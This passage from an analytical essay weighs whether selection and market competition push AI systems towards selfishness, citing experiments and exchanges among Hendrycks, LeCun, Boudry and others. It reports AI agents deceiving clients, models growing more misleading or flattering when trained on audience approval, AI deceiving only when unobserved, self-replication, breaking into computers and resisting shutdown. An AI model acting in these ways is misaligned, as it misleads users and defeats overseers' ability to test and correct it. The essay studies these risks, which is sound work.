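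One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token (chunk of text) they wrote. Agents there initially wrote about 309 tokens per problem, enough to bankrupt them in the fifth round. By the end, agents averaged 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote less also reasoned less.

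The agents never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been scheming. Random rewording doesn't explain the decline either. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose rather than fell, from 38% to 67%, though the rise could be due to chance. So the collapse in accuracy is a clear case of selection producing a bad trait that nobody designed or rewarded.

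Ordinary customers could prevent this outcome, because few people would keep paying full price for answers that are wrong 90% of the time. When mistakes cost money, the same process made the agents much better. The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can act on AI, but it equally supports Cowen's view that the results depend on what people pay for. The careless agents might count as selfish in Hendrycks's sense, since their prompts spread at the customers' expense, but they did not seek power over anyone.

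Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied deception, which is closer to the traits that worry Hendrycks. AI agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios, and the client, another AI, could see only what the bidders said about themselves. After a session, an agent could review what had happened and rewrite its strategy. The agents drifted towards deception even without encouragement. In a version that explicitly allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% as it made more false claims.

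However, competition did not create this dishonesty from nothing. The six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions before any rewriting, even though their instructions didn't mention deception. Each agent revised its strategy only once, so the experiment can't show that deception would remain stable over many generations. It also involved individual agents learning from experience, rather than some agents leaving more copies than others.

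Selection can also make agents more cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game where they could give to each other, and the top half survived each generation. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running GPT-4o. The rules were the same, so whether cooperation rose or fell depended partly on the model that developers started with. That gives some support to LeCun's emphasis on design, although cooperation between AI systems would not necessarily benefit people.

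### Selfish is not the same as domineering

Even if competition makes AI selfish, Hendrycks's sense of the word covers much more than LeCun's drive to dominate. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves somebody unemployed, or if it is so charming that people object to switching it off. The first criterion would also apply to a power loom, which has no drives at all.

Hendrycks writes in his appendix that selfishness "does not necessarily entail collusion, power-seeking, or self-preservation". Natural selection favors whatever spreads, and dominating others is only sometimes the best way to do that. An agent that hoards power might lose to one that shares it with its copies, and an agent might sacrifice itself to save others that carry the same information, as a worker bee does when it stings an intruder.

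He nevertheless expects many successful agents to seek power and resist shutdown, because both would help them achieve their goals. This argument relies on instrumental convergence as well as selection. His closest equivalent to an evolved drive is what he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems could edit their own values, those that came to value their own spread above everything else would tend to outcompete the rest. They would then have something very like the survival instinct that LeCun says AI lacks. But this requires systems that control both their own values and their own copying, which is very different from a company choosing between two assistants.

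One of Hendrycks's remedies resembles LeCun's answer to TIME about good AIs stopping bad ones. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would band together, with human help, against any system that tried to seize power. He warns that this would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and would be catastrophic if the group colluded against people. LeCun's answer also depends on no system being that strong and on the good AIs not colluding against people, but he is much more confident that the good AIs would win.

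### Companies and armies under pressure

Bengio made a similar argument in May 2023, citing Hendrycks. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he writes that companies compete with each other, as do armies, while thousands or even millions of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems. People keep the more powerful versions and share how to make them. Bengio expects this to favour more autonomous AI, which can gather information and learn faster. The danger would be greatest if a system also discovered how to control its own reward, so that staying in operation to collect it became its main goal.

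Bengio agrees with LeCun that evolution gave animals their survival instinct, and he says developers should avoid designing one into AI. But he doesn't trust competing organisations to be careful enough. In his later *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he compares competition between companies to an arms race, in which each has a reason to sacrifice safety for performance unless something coordinates them. This challenges LeCun's premise about designers, because a designer who wants an obedient machine may still release a less reliable one if a competitor is about to do so.

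In Tegmark's version, people could lose control even if the machines are not selfish. Before the Toronto debate, he told The Hub that this could happen because companies without AI chief executives would lose to companies that had them. Armies without AI generals and countries without AI governments would lose in the same way. People would end up neither in charge nor economically useful. Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's debating partner, rejected a similar scenario when the interviewer described it to her. She said that humans are too large a part of what AI is, and that she saw no evidence that AI would soon be autonomous enough to replace everything humans do.

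Mitchell's reply is mostly about timing, and it has weakened as AI agents have taken on more work with less supervision. Tegmark assumes that owners, voters and soldiers would keep handing over authority even after they saw where it was leading. But if he is right, LeCun's staff of brilliant, obedient machines would not prevent the outcome, because each manager would still have a reason to delegate a little more to them than competitors did.

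## Does selection by people favour obedient AI?

LeCun's conclusion could hold even if AI goes through natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Hendrycks's conditions for natural selection, but deny that this will make AI selfish. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people decided which dogs had puppies.

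### Breeding and going feral

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with animal breeding, and he distinguished two kinds of selection. In methodical selection, breeders aim for a particular trait. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between definitions of natural selection. His conditions for it cover domesticated animals such as poodles as well as wild ones such as wolves, but his evidence that it produces selfish creatures comes from the wild. They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI development is less Darwinian than evolution in the wild, because engineers make large, deliberate changes and companies borrow ideas from their rivals. Most importantly, people with some foresight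 do the selecting.

Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI easily meets the test, because people decide which models to build. OpenAI developed GPT-5; it did not evolve from altered copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, which would put those traits at a disadvantage.

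They don't claim that domesticated AI is always safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that are best at killing. This limits how much the argument helps LeCun, because it supports only the prediction that AI will have the traits its breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to answer the worry that a ruthless market could push breeders into producing something they don't want. Airlines competed fiercely while flying became much safer. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

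Plane crashes are public and kill customers, so passengers, courts and regulators have reason to punish a careless airline. The comparison with AI is weaker for faults that customers don't notice or that mainly harm other people. Hendrycks also wants AI regulated like aviation, but he points out that aviation's rules "are written in blood" and wants rules for AI before accidents happen.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers understand AI much less well than they understand aircraft. They reply that breeders shaped plants and animals for millennia without knowing about genes. This is a good answer to the claim that selection must be blind if the selector doesn't understand the mechanism. But they also mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous, and people worry about similar surprises from AI.

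Boudry and Friederich also discuss an AI that hides its selfishness so that people will keep it. They argue that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is right, but an AI might become selfish in another way, such as by imitating people. An AI could also hide its plans because this helps it complete a task, which is the kind of argument Russell makes. Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside in their paper, so their point about domestication is a reply to Hendrycks but not to Russell.

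Their reassurance also depends on people continuing to control the copying of AI systems. If these systems began to reproduce without human supervision, they would resemble domestic animals that had gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could produce a drive for dominance and "pose a grave danger to human societies". They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, which is not very comforting because people would not control that process either.

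### How much choice do the breeders have?

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He argues that people nominally in control often have little real choice, because a developer that selects against selfish traits may lose to one that doesn't. Since people mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, he sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. In his most extreme example, wartime leaders who expect certain defeat unless they give AI more autonomy might rationally do so, even with a 10% chance of losing control.

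But dog breeders also compete, and those who sell to families have good reason to breed gentle dogs. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for cases like the war, where the buyer wants to defeat someone and everyone shares the danger.

He also argues that people cannot select against faults they cannot see. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose a developer examines 100 candidate systems, of which 90 are honest, eight deceive people even during tests and two deceive them only when nobody is checking. A test that catches those eight leaves 92 systems, two of them deceptive. The share of deceptive systems falls from 10% to about 2%, but repeating the test will not reduce it further. If the two remaining deceivers also earn more for their owners, their share will grow, as the lax agents' share did in the earlier example.

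Boudry and Friederich reply that selfishness could build up gradually only if designers failed for many generations to notice it and select against it, and they see no compelling reason to expect that. Much depends on whether the deception does damage that people can trace to the system.

Finally, people may depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it. Hendrycks compares withdrawing such a system to shutting down the internet to redesign it securely. The comparison with breeding looks weakest here, because a breeder loses little by excluding one vicious dog.

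### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, three scientists took up the dispute in "Evolvable AI", a paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution. They warn that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does. Boudry and Friederich draw almost the same distinction, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think even breeding could fail.

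*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over their animals and plants, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. It also warns that any imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Manipulation does not require high intelligence, since even the simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

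Boudry replied in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he condensed into a PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral". He pointed out that for decades people have selected chess computers for greater ability without making them harder to control. He wrote that a desire for dominance or self-preservation must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

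The chess example supports him on motive but is little evidence about ability, because a chess program's moves can't affect anything beyond the board, however well it plays. Developers now select AI agents for skill at writing code and using computers, and those skills would help an agent escape, whatever its reason for trying. Boudry's list of possible sources is also too short. In the experiment described earlier, researchers produced self-preserving behaviour by training models on short example conversations about shutdown, without programming it directly or running thousands of generations.

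The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people breed AI. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developers have released its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming, since some users will select for addictiveness, evasion of filters or skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced the old varieties of dogs and crops, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AI will become selfish. That seems right, but a single dangerous breed could still do a lot of harm. Boudry accepts that harm is possible but blames human intentions, as with addictive cigarettes. Even if that may settle who is responsible, the danger remains.

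They also disagree about how close AI is to evolving without human control. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the successful ones produce further versions. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. He contrasts the machine with Tierra, a contained digital world where programs with no set goal copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and where parasites and deception evolved. Boudry has the better case here, because the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a form of breeding.

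Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, used the precautionary principle to argue that regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They argued that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They conceded that this ability had not evolved, but said that it would allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

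Boudry responded again in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He agreed that developers will have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, but said that dog breeders have always judged dogs that way. The risks differ in scale, however, because a dog with a rare fault can hurt only the people near it, while a developer may release a model with a rare fault to millions of users.

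He also denied that language models truly deceive anyone, because a moth's false markings help its genes to spread, while a deployed model gains nothing from misleading a user and does nothing without a request. One reader objected in the comments that AI agents now pursue goals, if only over about an hour, and cited the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI still decided which models to train and release, so that incident was not evolution in the wild, but it does show that people can control a system's reproduction without controlling what it does.

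Still, the two sides disagree fairly little about what to do in practice. Müller and his co-authors want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects some to escape eventually, by accident or through malice, but thinks defenders could contain them as they contain computer viruses, with the help of obedient AI. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators still need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

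### What have people rewarded so far?

Boudry argues that developers already select against deception by retraining models that show it. He cites Will Rinehart's claim that competition is pushing companies towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. This is encouraging, but such tests reward good behaviour that testers can see, and Hendrycks is worried about bad behaviour that they miss.

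In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models are trained on an audience's choices. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. For each product, candidate or story, the audience compared two messages, and the researchers trained the model that wrote them on the one most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

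GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model beat the original 55.9% of the time.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
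| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. Nobody had asked for false claims, so this resembles Darwin's unconscious selection. Training the models to please an audience also made them slightly less obedient, because they became worse at following the explicit instruction to be truthful.

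The changes were mostly small, though. The paper's best-known result combines a 6.3% increase in sales from one training method with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from another. The method with the 6.3% gain increased deception by only 5.7%, less than the variation between repeated measurements. Even the 14% rise amounts to about three extra misleading pitches per 1,000, far too few to explain most of a six-point gain. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer falsehoods, so deception was not necessary for success.

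The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The rise in deception was less robust. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The simulated customers never received the products, whereas a real customer could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

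Developers can also restrict what their customers select for. When the researchers tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clearer case of selection for pleasing people. The company withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Users in early trials had liked the new version, although some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. The quick reversal supports Boudry's view that developers correct traits they dislike. But this flattery was easy to notice, and OpenAI corrected it only after releasing the update to the public.

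When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This partly supports Hendrycks's point about dependence, since users' attachment kept the model available for another six months. But there is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to stay in use, and its popularity gave it no power over OpenAI. It would be harder to withdraw a system that runs a bank's daily operations.
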